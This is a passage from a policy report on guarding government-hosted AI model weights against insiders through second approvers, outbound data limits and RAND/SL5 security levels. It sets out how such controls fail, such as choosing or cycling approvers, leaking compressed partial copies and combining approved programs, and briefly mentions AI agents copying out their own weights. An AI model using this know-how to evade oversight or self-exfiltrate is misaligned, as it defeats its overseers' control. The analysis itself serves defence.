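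Suppose two agencies each have 50 employees who would steal secrets if they thought they could get away with it. The first agency has no effective controls, so all 50 steal, but only five thefts come to light because nobody is watching. The second has good controls, which deter 35 of the 50. Of the 15 who try, the agency stops five and quietly dismisses them. The other ten succeed, and monitoring later exposes five of them. The public hears of five thefts at each agency, although the first suffered 50 and the second ten.

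Undetected insiders skew the record the other way, making the controls look better than they are. Snowden and Schulte gave their files to people who meant to publish them, so their employers were certain to find out. A spy who sells to one discreet buyer gives no such warning, and John Walker sold the Navy's cryptographic keys for years before the FBI arrested him. The Shadow Brokers' tools may also have come from an undetected insider. FCW noted in 2017 that this was unclear, and the government has never publicly settled the question.

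These cases therefore cannot show how often the three practices work, but they are better evidence of how insiders got past particular controls. The insider in each of the four large thefts could copy the files without a second person's approval, so none of the thefts tested dual authorisation. The cases do show that organisations have a poor record of putting such controls in place and keeping them working. Three years after Snowden, the NSA still had unlocked racks at three of the four sites that auditors visited, despite having money, expertise and the attention of Congress.

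An agency can get less biased evidence by testing its own controls. The Defense Department's auditors did this on a small scale when they tried the server racks themselves instead of relying on the NSA's report that the measure was complete. In a more demanding test, a trusted administrator would try to copy a harmless file that looks valuable, without telling her colleagues, and the agency would record whether anyone noticed and how long it took. Repeated often enough, such tests would give a detection rate, which court cases cannot provide. They would not measure deterrence, because the administrator knows she will not go to prison.

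## When does a second person add protection?

None of the four large thefts tested dual authorisation, so evidence of how well it works has to come from elsewhere. Dual authorisation works only if the second approver, who must consent before the requester's command runs, decides independently, pays attention and understands the request. Economists have used bribery games to study whether two officials decide independently, and hospital researchers have observed how carefully nurses check each other's work. A Pentagon computing arrangement that reporters uncovered in 2025 shows what happens when the supervisor knows less than the person being supervised.

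### The odds that both people are willing

Suppose 1 administrator in 1,000 would be willing to steal a model's weights. If an agency pairs two administrators and neither influences the other, the chance that both are willing is tiny:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

But a willing administrator may try to recruit her partner. Suppose she succeeds 5 percent of the time:

1/1,000 × 5% = 50 in 1,000,000

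If either member of the pair might recruit the other, the risk is about 100 in a million. The rule still helps, because without it 1,000 in a million administrators could act alone. With only one possible recruiter, requiring a partner makes a theft 20 times less likely, compared with 1,000 times in the first calculation.

The 5 percent is an assumption, and it would be too low for someone who recruited as readily as John Walker. Failed approaches can also help the agency. At 5 percent, the partner refuses nineteen times out of twenty and then knows about the plan. If the partner reports it, the agency learns of an insider whom its background checks may never have flagged.

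### Bribery games with two officials

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to make a decision together. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 participants at the University of Munich. One participant played a company and could offer a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. Another played an official, who could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and grant the company a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units and gave the company 16, but took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. Each group played ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery.

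In some sessions, two officials had to decide together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they disagreed even after that, the honest choice stood, so either official could veto a corrupt deal by refusing it.

The share of possible deals that ended corruptly rose from 25 percent with one official to 47 percent with two when each received the full bribe, and to 42 percent when they split it. Pairs who initially disagreed about granting the favour still granted it in 73 percent of cases in the full-bribe version and 53 percent in the split version. Only about one in eight of their messages mentioned the harm to others. Schickora concluded that pairs were better than individuals at working out how to earn the most, which meant rewarding large bribes so that more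 would follow.

Communication probably explains part of this result. The economists Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch ran a game in which two people had to agree before paying a bribe, and could not talk to each other. The rule had no effect when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) compared pairs of officials who could talk with pairs who could not. It is weak evidence, because it was a student seminar project in which 177 people played for snacks. When the officials could not talk, each accepted 50 percent of the bribes offered, and both accepted in 25 percent of cases, exactly what independent decisions would produce. When they could chat for 30 seconds first, each accepted 52 percent, and both accepted in 41 percent of cases. Talking made the officials much better at coordinating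 but hardly more likely to accept bribes individually.

In these games both members of the pair gained from the corrupt deal, whereas a second approver at an agency usually earns nothing when a colleague's request goes through. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested how much the second person's incentive matters. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then did the same. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros, and otherwise they earned nothing. Honest pairs would match in 16.7 percent of rounds. Actual pairs reported matches in 81.5 percent, and half of the second players claimed a match in all twenty rounds. People who played both roles alone reported matches in 55 percent.

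When the second player received a fixed €1, matches fell to about 42 percent. That is half the rate with shared profits but more than twice the honest rate, so many second players lied only to benefit a stranger. An agency should therefore avoid rewarding approvers for how quickly a project moves or how many requests they clear, though some approvers will still go along with a colleague just to be helpful.

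*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined experiments like these, with 10,923 participants in total. People lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as a game went on. Both findings are reasons to change the pairs often. In an earlier bribery game, Klaus Abbink found that bribes fell by almost half when companies met a new official each round instead of the same one throughout.

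Cleared administrators would probably collude less readily than these participants, many of whom were students taking small sums with little or no risk of punishment. Leib and colleagues found more joint dishonesty in laboratories than in field studies, and less when it harmed other people. An administrator who helps steal weights could go to prison for decades. But the laboratory pairs were usually strangers with a minute or less to persuade each other, while an insider can spend years befriending a colleague before asking for anything. The experiments show that a veto can fail even when it is easy to use, but they don't measure how often it would fail on a classified network.

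### Nurses who check each other's doses

Most second approvers will be honest, but an honest approver may still miss a malicious request. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The check is independent if the second nurse works through the details without hearing the first nurse's answer, and primed if the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the dose she has calculated.

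Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these. The nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 (1 percent) were independent, while 92.5 percent were primed and the rest were incomplete or missing.

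The required checks had no clear effect on errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses. Where double-checking was optional, nurses chose it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were then 29 percent lower. Nurses who ask for a check because something worries them may get a more careful one, and they may also be more careful to begin with. An observational study cannot separate these explanations, and 36 cases are too few to show whether independent checks work.

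Simulations provide better evidence on that question, because researchers can plant errors and assign nurses to conditions at random. AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) summarises one such trial, in which double checks found more errors than single checks. In a more recent simulation, independent double checks raised the share of planted errors that experienced nurses caught from 63 to 83 percent. Nurses with less than five years' experience gained nothing, and they caught fewer errors as the first of two checkers than when they worked alone, which suggests that they relied on the second checker.

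*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* uses observation of children's wards to describe how checks become a formality. The hospital wanted two signatures, staff were short of time, and the doses seldom changed. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole procedure for a dose she had given for three shifts, saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses also skipped checks because they were interrupted or no second nurse was free. They recommend reserving independent checks for higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them.

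An agency that requires two approvals for every restart of an AI server should expect its approvers to behave like these nurses. After seeing hundreds of harmless requests, they will click "approve" out of habit.

An approver's job is harder in an agency than in a hospital because a determined insider will deliberately shape what the approver expects to see, whereas a nurse who miscalculates a dose is not trying to hide the mistake. The insider can describe a real fault accurately and put one harmful line among twenty necessary ones. Checks that miss accidental errors would probably miss many deliberate ones too.

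### The digital escorts

The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department computer systems. Only US citizens with security clearances may have access to the department's most sensitive data, so Microsoft paired the engineers with "digital escorts" who met those requirements. The engineers explained what needed doing, and the escorts entered the commands. According to ProPublica, Microsoft developed this arrangement to satisfy defence officials who were worried about its foreign employees.

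The government had checked the escorts' loyalty, but it needed people who could also understand the commands. ProPublica found that escorts often lacked the technical knowledge to police engineers far more skilled than themselves, and that some were former military personnel with little experience of writing software. An escort could in principle refuse any command, but one that opened a hidden route into the system could look to them much like one that repaired a fault.

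Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica obtained the security plan that the company had given the Defense Department and found no mention of foreign engineers or operations in China. Microsoft declined to comment on the omissions. Within days of the first report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems, and Microsoft announced that it had stopped using engineers in China for this work. ProPublica reported that in August the Pentagon formally warned the company about a "breach of trust" and ordered an audit and an investigation.

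In September, the Pentagon banned suppliers from using staff based in China on the department's systems and required a digital record of any maintenance by foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). These rules are narrower than Hegseth's statement in July, since requiring records implies that some foreign engineers will continue to do maintenance. The records should help investigators if someone with the right skills reads them.

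The reporting describes a vulnerability, not a known theft, so it doesn't show how many malicious commands an escort would have missed. The problem could also arise without foreign engineers. Few people in an ordinary agency understand how a large AI model runs, and a manager who approves the only specialist's work is about as poorly placed as an escort to spot a malicious command.

### Why more checkers can make things worse

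Adding a third approver may not make up for a weak second one. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that extra guards could make nuclear sites less secure. People who know that others are also responsible for a task may put less effort into it, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who believe they have a reliable backup may take more risks. Each additional guard is also another potential insider threat, with a weapon and knowledge of the site.

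American fighter pilots made a mistake of this kind over northern Iraq in April 1994. The lead pilot flew past two helicopters and identified them as Iraqi. His wingman, who was supposed to confirm this, could not tell what they were and radioed only that he saw two. The lead pilot took the reply as confirmation. They shot down both helicopters, which belonged to the US Army, and killed 26 people. The wingman had heard the lead pilot's identification before making his own check, and each man could believe that the other had identified the helicopters.

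Sagan's point about additional insiders applies less directly to approvers who can only say yes or no, because they cannot steal anything alone. It applies fully if the agency lets approvers open the files they are deciding on. Someone who approves the copying of weights needs to know which files will move and where, but does not need read access to them.

In a 2014 guide to insider threats, Sagan and the nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn warned organisations not to assume that conspiracies are impossible. Many nuclear sites planned for only one insider, although about 10 percent of the crimes in one database of insider crimes involved several. In 1998, Russian authorities said they had stopped a group of employees at a nuclear weapons facility from stealing 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Bunn and Sagan also discussed the 1984 murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi,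 who was shot by two of her bodyguards. Both were authorised to be there, but they had arranged to be at the same gate. One had swapped duties with a colleague, and the other had claimed a stomach upset so that he could stand near a lavatory.

### Who picks the approver?

Letting a requester choose her own approver weakens the control even if nobody else is dishonest. Suppose 10 percent of approvers are careless and accept anything that looks routine. If software assigns an approver at random, a malicious request reaches a careless one 10 percent of the time. Now suppose the requester knows her colleagues' habits and may choose among 20 of them. She fails only if all 20 are careful:

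Chance that all 20 are careful: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Chance that at least one is careless: 100% − 12% = 88%

Many approval systems have a similar weakness because they send each request to a whole group and accept the first answer. The requester can message the colleague she prefers, or wait until that colleague is the only one on duty.

Random assignment also fails if she can withdraw a request and try again. After ten attempts, each with a new approver, she has a 65 percent chance of having reached a careless one. The system should therefore lock the command before it picks an approver, and send any resubmitted request to the original approver. Reviewers should also look into anyone who withdraws requests unusually often.

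Random assignment also makes an accomplice less useful, much more so for rare commands than for everyday ones. If one of the 20 approvers is an accomplice, each request has a 5 percent chance of reaching that person. An administrator who makes 48 requests a year, like those at the pensions agency, would have a 91 percent chance of being assigned her accomplice at least once. With only four requests a year, the chance is 19 percent, and extra requests would stand out.

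Rotating approvers every few months gives two people less time to develop the kind of mutual tolerance that grew in the laboratory games. However, a new approver knows less about the system and may approve things out of ignorance. An agency with only three or four specialists cannot rotate them much. It might borrow approvers from another agency that runs the same model, which would also make it harder for the requester to know their habits.

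### Making it possible to refuse

An approver has to be able to refuse a request without suffering for it. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that junior nurses hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Checking can also be unpopular. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a chance to cheat when reporting their performance and assigned each a leader who could verify the report. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. If the rules require a check on every high-risk request, the approver's questions may seem less like a personal accusation.

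Approvers should also report to someone other than the requester's manager, who may want the work finished quickly. This does not help if both managers answer to a superior who wants the command approved. A separate manager also gives approvers someone to tell about a suspicious request or an attempt to recruit them. Leib suggested in Scientific American that people who report wrongdoing should be forgiven for their own part in it. Otherwise, an administrator who has already approved one improper request may feel unable to report the next.

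Finally, the approver needs something to check the request against. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from at least two different sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. An approver who sees only the requester's explanation has one source and can do little more than judge whether it sounds plausible. The system should show the approver the exact command, what it will change, and a fault report that the requester did not write. After approval, it should run only that command, so that the requester cannot substitute another. An approver who cannot understand what the command does should, by default, refuse and ask for help.

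To test whether approvers use this information, managers can occasionally submit a request that should be refused. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays their screeners examine. An approver who accepts a planted request may need better training, fewer requests to handle, or a clearer display. If most approvers accept it, the second signature is giving the agency little protection.

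## How could the rules cover copying model weights?

A second approver can stop a colleague from copying a model's weights only if the copying requires her consent. Cryptographic keys stay in a safe until two people take them out, but servers read the weights every time the model answers a question, so using the weights involves no similar step for a second person to watch.

Weights are also far larger than keys. Those of some leading models already filled a terabyte or more in 2024, about 30 billion times the size of a 32-byte key. An agency may keep them on its running servers, in backups and at a second site at the same time. Stolen weights also stay useful for as long as the model does. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million. Someone who has the weights of such a model can run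 it for less than half a cent per 750 words.

The two-person rule therefore has to take a different form, in which two people approve access to the machines that hold the weights and a separate control limits how much data can leave them. Without that limit, an administrator with approved access could copy everything.

Such a limit is possible because the weights are so large. Know-how is harder to protect because a technique for building better AI can leak in a brief conversation or through a glance at a screen, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). An agency that only runs a finished model has less of this know-how to lose than the company that trained it.

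### Two people for every request

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the best-documented example. The company introduced these protections with its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

An employee who needs access to the weights identifies herself with a physical security key and explains why she needs it. A second person must authorise the request when she makes it. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. This is just-in-time access with a second approver, much like the pensions agency's procedure for a full disk. Anthropic expects it to make the theft of any one employee's account less likely to expose the weights, and to give security staff less activity to monitor.

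However, the second person approves access rather than each command, so the employee could spend part of the approved time copying the weights. Anthropic did not specify who may act as the second person, or whether the requester can choose them. It also acknowledged that it was still reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. If any of those exceptions or bypasses apply to the weights, someone may be able to reach them without a second person.

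RAND recommends treating copying as a separate and much rarer privilege. Most people who work with a model never need to read the weights file. Users can send and receive text, and researchers can adjust a model through an interface that never returns the weights. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own programs on the weights with limited output, at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and the organisation would fix the number of copies in advance.

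Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A well-designed interface makes the number of people with access matter less, but designing one is difficult. Even a program that returns a single weight would let someone copy the whole model by running it billions of times.

### Limiting what can leave

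Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It called this control experimental and its first version preliminary. The idea is that ordinary answers need little bandwidth, while copying the weights out would either take a very long time or cause a jump in traffic that security staff could notice and block.

A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 megabits a second, which is slow even for a home connection, copying it takes:

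8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

At 1 megabit a second it takes about 93 days. These rates are illustrations, not Anthropic's own limits.

The delay helps only if someone notices the copying before it finishes. Suppose staff review the traffic records once a week, the minimum frequency for audit records on American national security systems. By the first review, a thief could have copied three-quarters of the file at 10 megabits a second, or about 8 percent at 1 megabit a second.

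She may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and a copy that keeps only 4 bits per weight is a quarter of the size and still works reasonably well. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of one of Mistral's models. Many models also contain parts called experts and use only some of them for any one question. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities, and advises organisations to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the file's size.

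RAND therefore proposes much tighter limits. At the fourth of its five security levels, the data leaving the protected system in a year might total no more than 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a terabyte of weights, this allows an average of about 13 kilobits a second, slower than most dial-up modems of the 1990s.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy a version one-tenth the size |
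|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 5 percent of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |

Such a limit would cripple a public chatbot, but a government agency has far fewer users. Suppose 1,000 officials each receive 5,000 words a day from the model, at about six bytes a word, on 250 working days:

1,000 × 5,000 × 6 × 250 = 7.5 billion bytes, or 7.5 gigabytes a year

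That is less than 1 percent of a terabyte. A service with a million users who had the same habits would send out 7.5 terabytes, several times the size of the model. Images and detailed logs would use up the agency's allowance faster. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them out.

Research is harder to fit under a limit than office work. In RAND's example, a researcher with a monthly quota of one gigabyte would need more than eighty years to take out a terabyte alone. But fifty researchers conspiring with the same quota could take a terabyte in 20 months, or a version one-tenth the size in two months. RAND's experts argued heatedly over output limits in general. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would not work and would severely hinder legitimate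 use.

A limit on data leaving the system has to cover every way out, including portable drives, which bypass the network. Peter Williams used one to carry out his employer's exploits. An administrator who can raise the limit for an hour can also evade it. At its higher security levels, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example through a cable that cannot carry more, so that nobody can change it with a command. The cable would also slow down an AI agent that tried to copy out its own weights. It would not hinder a faction that was content to run the model on the government's own servers, because the weights would never have to leave.

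### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic intended its 2025 protections to cover criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic insiders", but not states that target the company specifically or "sophisticated insiders". It distinguished the two kinds of insider by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider has access to systems that process model weights, or can request it, while a basic insider has no such access, even temporarily.

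By this definition, everyone who can make a request under the two-party control is a sophisticated insider. The control still applies to them and would probably stop some of them, but Anthropic did not commit to defending the weights against them. Most administrators of the servers that run a government model would be in the excluded group.

When Anthropic announced the measures in May 2025, it promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Such insiders were still out of scope in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote in a risk report that defending against them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved" (quoted in Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

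Other laboratories have been less specific. OpenAI's safety framework calls for safeguards that withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company, according to Delaney and colleagues. But Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, found no commitment in the framework to any particular security measure, even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further, requiring signatories to protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out.

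Companies have a legitimate reason to say little in public about their insider controls, since a detailed account would help an insider plan. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report confidentially to regulators instead. The reports would include roughly how many people have each kind of access and cover the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. A government customer could ask its suppliers for the same figures.

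### RAND's five security levels

RAND gave the industry a common scale for comparing such promises. It interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies and set out five levels of protection against weight theft. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main protections against copying |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted storage and a log of who opened the weights |
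| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights on servers only, hardware keys for logging in, checks for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces, several approvals for each full copy, no permanent access |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Outbound limits in hardware, encryption inside the chips, stricter vetting |
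| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network and supervision of everyone with access |

Insiders first appear at SL3 in RAND's report, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to an organisation at SL2. Nevo, the report's first author, criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He was referring to the second version of Google DeepMind's framework, which the company replaced in September 2025.

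At SL4, RAND recommends guards and electronic systems that prevent one person, or two people together, from physically reaching the weights without further approval. This is stricter than two-person integrity and would have hindered even two spies working together, such as John Walker and Jerry Whitworth. RAND also recommends vetting people with direct access as strictly as the Personnel Reliability Program does, though Walker passed that programme.

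The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some believed that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. No company had built such a system that could be tested, so the upper levels are informed guesses about what would work. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, estimated in the talk *Security* that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She stressed that companies do not publish this information.

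### The SL5 draft standard

In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of a standard for RAND's top security level, SL5. Their SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach that level within six months of deciding to. Security staff from several AI companies contributed, including the heads of security at OpenAI and Fluidstack, a data-centre company, but they do not necessarily endorse every requirement. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It adds requirements to NIST's catalogue of controls and concentrates on those that take years to prepare.

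The draft keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", small networks inside a larger one that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Anyone who needs to move more must carry it on an encrypted drive.

Engineers are not allowed to write and run code interactively inside an enclave. To run a program on the weights, an engineer has to write it elsewhere and have it tested and signed, and the enclave runs only programs with a valid signature. This addresses the main weakness of Anthropic's two-party control, because reviewers can examine exactly what will run before they approve it, though they still have to recognise whether it is harmful.

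Two people must authorise operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian, the most heavily vetted class of employee. The company decides which other commands need two approvals. The draft also applies two-person integrity to the secure zones that house the equipment, so two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside. Only custodians may enter without an escort. A custodian must accompany everyone else, including repair technicians, and the company logs what they do. If the custodian doesn't understand the technician's work, the escort rule could fail as Microsoft's digital escorts did.

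Custodians are the highest of five personnel tiers. Employees in every tier fill in a private version of the government's security clearance questionnaire. For the top two tiers, investigators also interview the employee and people who know her. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Employees in the third tier must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those in the fourth must also give notice of travel. Custodians accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. Monitoring also increases with each tier, from occasional checks of criminal records to close observation of everything a custodian does on the most sensitive systems.

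Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They call private vetting "inherently limited" because a company can use only records that private employers can legally see. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict monitoring. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. Their draft relies on dual authorisation partly to make up for the limits of private vetting.

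A government host can vet its staff more thoroughly than a private laboratory can, since the state already investigates people who hold clearances. But Nathan Laatsch and Harold Martin both held clearances, so the host still needs the second approver.

The draft also leaves several of its requirements open. It sets no figure for the outbound limit, and it lets a company's own security chief certify that the buildings comply. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The NSA's record with two-person access suggests that an outside inspector should test the physical access controls.

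### What a government host could do now

An agency or its cloud provider could adopt the approval controls with equipment it probably already has. It would first list every copy of the weights, including backups and retired models, because a rule about copying does not protect a copy that nobody remembers. It could then add the copying commands to its AC-3(2) list of commands that need two approvals, and require a senior official outside the administrators' team to approve each new full copy. Stored backups can stay encrypted under a key that only a quorum can use, but running servers must decrypt the weights to use them.

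This would take little staff time. The pensions agency's twenty administrators make 48 access requests each a year. If a second approver spends ten minutes on each request, the total is 160 hours a year, about a month of one person's work. Outbound limits would take more effort to set up, because the agency first has to find out what normally leaves its servers. Anthropic found that doing this also helped it detect suspicious traffic.

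The agency can also test whether the controls work. RAND recommends running a program beside the weights that repeatedly tries to send data to the outside world, so that staff can find an open route before a thief does. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server, with an alarm that sounds if anyone opens it. Many experts doubt that such traps work, and a determined insider who helped to set one would avoid it.

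All of these rules have to bind the cloud provider's staff as well as the agency's. Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have insider-threat protections, audit logs and approval controls for deploying models. A government could write similar terms into its contracts and add a right to inspect.

### What needs new chips and buildings

Even with these measures, an administrator who controls a running server can usually read the weights in its memory. Preventing this requires confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted and decrypts it only inside a protected area. The protected area generates its own key and runs only signed programs, which return only the model's answers. An administrator with full rights over the server would then see only encrypted data, and the weights would be protected much like a key in a hardware security module.

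RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the most promising next step, but in 2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use. By March 2026 it still fell short of what SL5 needs. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and the manufacturers do not claim that the protection resists physical attacks. Chip designers have to include the missing features before production begins, so agencies that want them must negotiate years ahead. An insider might also combine several approved programs to extract weights that none of them would reveal alone, and there is no established defence against this yet.

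The buildings would take longer still. The SL5 draft calls for windowless rooms, metal shielding against radio signals, and double doors that control entry. Agencies already build such rooms for secret intelligence, but filling one with the power and cooling equipment of an AI data centre is a different task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice at AI companies does not reach SL5.

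Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the government own them and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with its national laboratories. He recommends starting with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. Most agencies only need to run finished models, so a pilot might serve several of them long before a full facility was ready.

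### How much slower would the work become?

RAND's experts gave very different estimates of how much the strictest controls would reduce productivity, and they had no measurements to settle the question. The ban on interactive coding would probably be the most noticeable change. An engineer tracking down a fault usually tries something, looks at the result and tries again. If this takes ten attempts and each program needs a day for testing and signing, a job that used to take an afternoon would take two working weeks.

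Safety research would suffer too, because popular tools for studying a model's internals need to read all its weights, and RAND notes that these tools do not fit any of its recommended interfaces. Researchers might use the same tools to look for hidden behaviour that a saboteur had trained into the model, so a control against theft could make sabotage harder to find. The SL5 draft allows this research inside an enclave, but only with programs tested and signed beforehand.

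Developers would face most of these drawbacks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several distant sites may become impossible, because the enclaves could exchange large amounts of data only on physical drives. An agency that runs a finished model changes it far less often and can do without most of the flexibility that developers would lose.

Staff would be the agency's main expense. Keeping two custodians in the secure zone around the clock would take 17,520 hours of work a year, enough for ten full-time employees. Leaving the zone locked and empty most of the time would be much cheaper, but repairs at night would have to wait for two custodians to arrive.

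At SL5, RAND expects security to take priority over keeping the model running, so staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. A pensions agency could manage without its model for a few days, but a military command in a crisis would press for an exception. The command should agree the procedure for any exception in advance, including who must be present and how the weights stay encrypted, because an insider could use a hurried exception to steal the weights.

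## How could they cover changing a deployment or launching an instance?

Copying a model's weights is rare enough that an agency can require a second person every time. But administrators change deployments and launch instances every day, and software often does it automatically. For example, a scheduling program may start extra instances when officials log in each morning and shut them down in the evening. Requiring a second person for every one of these acts would keep an approver busy all day. The agency therefore has to decide which acts need a second person and find less burdensome ways to control the rest.

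### Nine things an administrator might do

Suppose the pensions agency runs an assistant that 1,000 officials use to look up rules, summarise claims and draft letters. The frequencies below are invented but plausible for a system of that size.

| Act | Harm possible | Times a year | Approval | Emergency route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the current version | A short outage | 1,000 | None | Not needed |
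| Install a software patch | Hidden code that copies data or skips checks | 100 | Second approver, after automated tests | Return to the previous approved version |
| Change the instructions | Misleading advice, or unfair treatment of some claimants | 50 | Second approver, who sees the new text and sample answers | Return to the previous approved version |
| Disable a filter | The assistant reveals private files or helps with forbidden tasks | 4 | Second approver from outside the team, for 24 hours at most | Call the approver on duty, or switch the assistant off |
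| Fine-tune the model | Hidden behaviour, or loss of the model's trained caution | 2 | Second approver, who checks the training data and test results | None: keep the old weights |
| Add a group of users | People with no right to the files can search them | 12 | Second approver from the office that owns the files | Access for named people for 24 hours, with a review the next day |
| Delete logs early | Evidence of every other act disappears | 2 | Second approver from outside the team | None: add storage |
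| Start an instance | Extra capacity for an unapproved purpose | 5,000 | None, within the quota and from an approved configuration | Not needed |
| Double the computing quota | Unapproved work on a large scale | 2 | Second approver, who sees the purpose | A 25 percent rise for 24 hours, with an alarm |

These acts add up to 6,172 a year. At ten minutes each, approving all of them would take about 1,030 hours, more than half of one employee's working year. Restarts and new instances make up 97 percent of the total, and checking them would soon become a formality, like the nurses' checks of routine doses. If restarts and new instances didn't need approval, 172 requests would remain, and the approver could spend half an hour on each in 86 hours a year.

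Restarts and new instances don't need a second person because they reproduce something that two people have already approved. The other seven acts do, because they create something new or remove a safeguard. Patches are the hardest of these to check, since one may contain thousands of changed lines and most are harmless. They still need a reviewer because someone can hide malicious code in a routine program, as Rajendrasinh Makwana did with code that would have erased Fannie Mae's servers.

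Two of the emergency routes let one person loosen a limit, by giving named people access or by raising the quota by 25 percent. Both changes end after 24 hours, and each leads to a review or an alarm. The other routes do not let one person make the assistant more permissive. Any administrator may switch it off, tighten a filter or remove a user without asking, but needs a colleague to undo a restriction outside the two emergency routes above. This suits a pensions agency, whose staff could work without the assistant for a few days. A military command might also have to require two people for a shutdown, because a saboteur could do serious harm by switching off its AI system during an attack.

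### Reviewed and signed configuration

Most of a deployment's settings are text, including the standing instructions, the filter settings and the list of databases the model can reach. The agency can keep these files in a repository, which records every version and who made each change. An administrator who wants a change edits a copy and submits it. A second person sees the old and new text side by side, and the change cannot take effect until that person approves it.

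A separate program then packages the approved files and calculates a fingerprint, a 256-bit number that depends on every character in the files. Changing one comma alters about half of the bits. A hardware security module signs the fingerprint with a key that no administrator can read. Only the module can create this signature, which any server can check.

The signature proves only that the files went through review. Suppose a filter scores each answer from 0 to 1 for the risk that it exposes personal data, and blocks anything above 0.5. An administrator who raises the limit to 0.99 has practically disabled the filter, though the settings still list it as on. Software should flag every line that loosens a safeguard so the approver doesn't have to find it among harmless edits.

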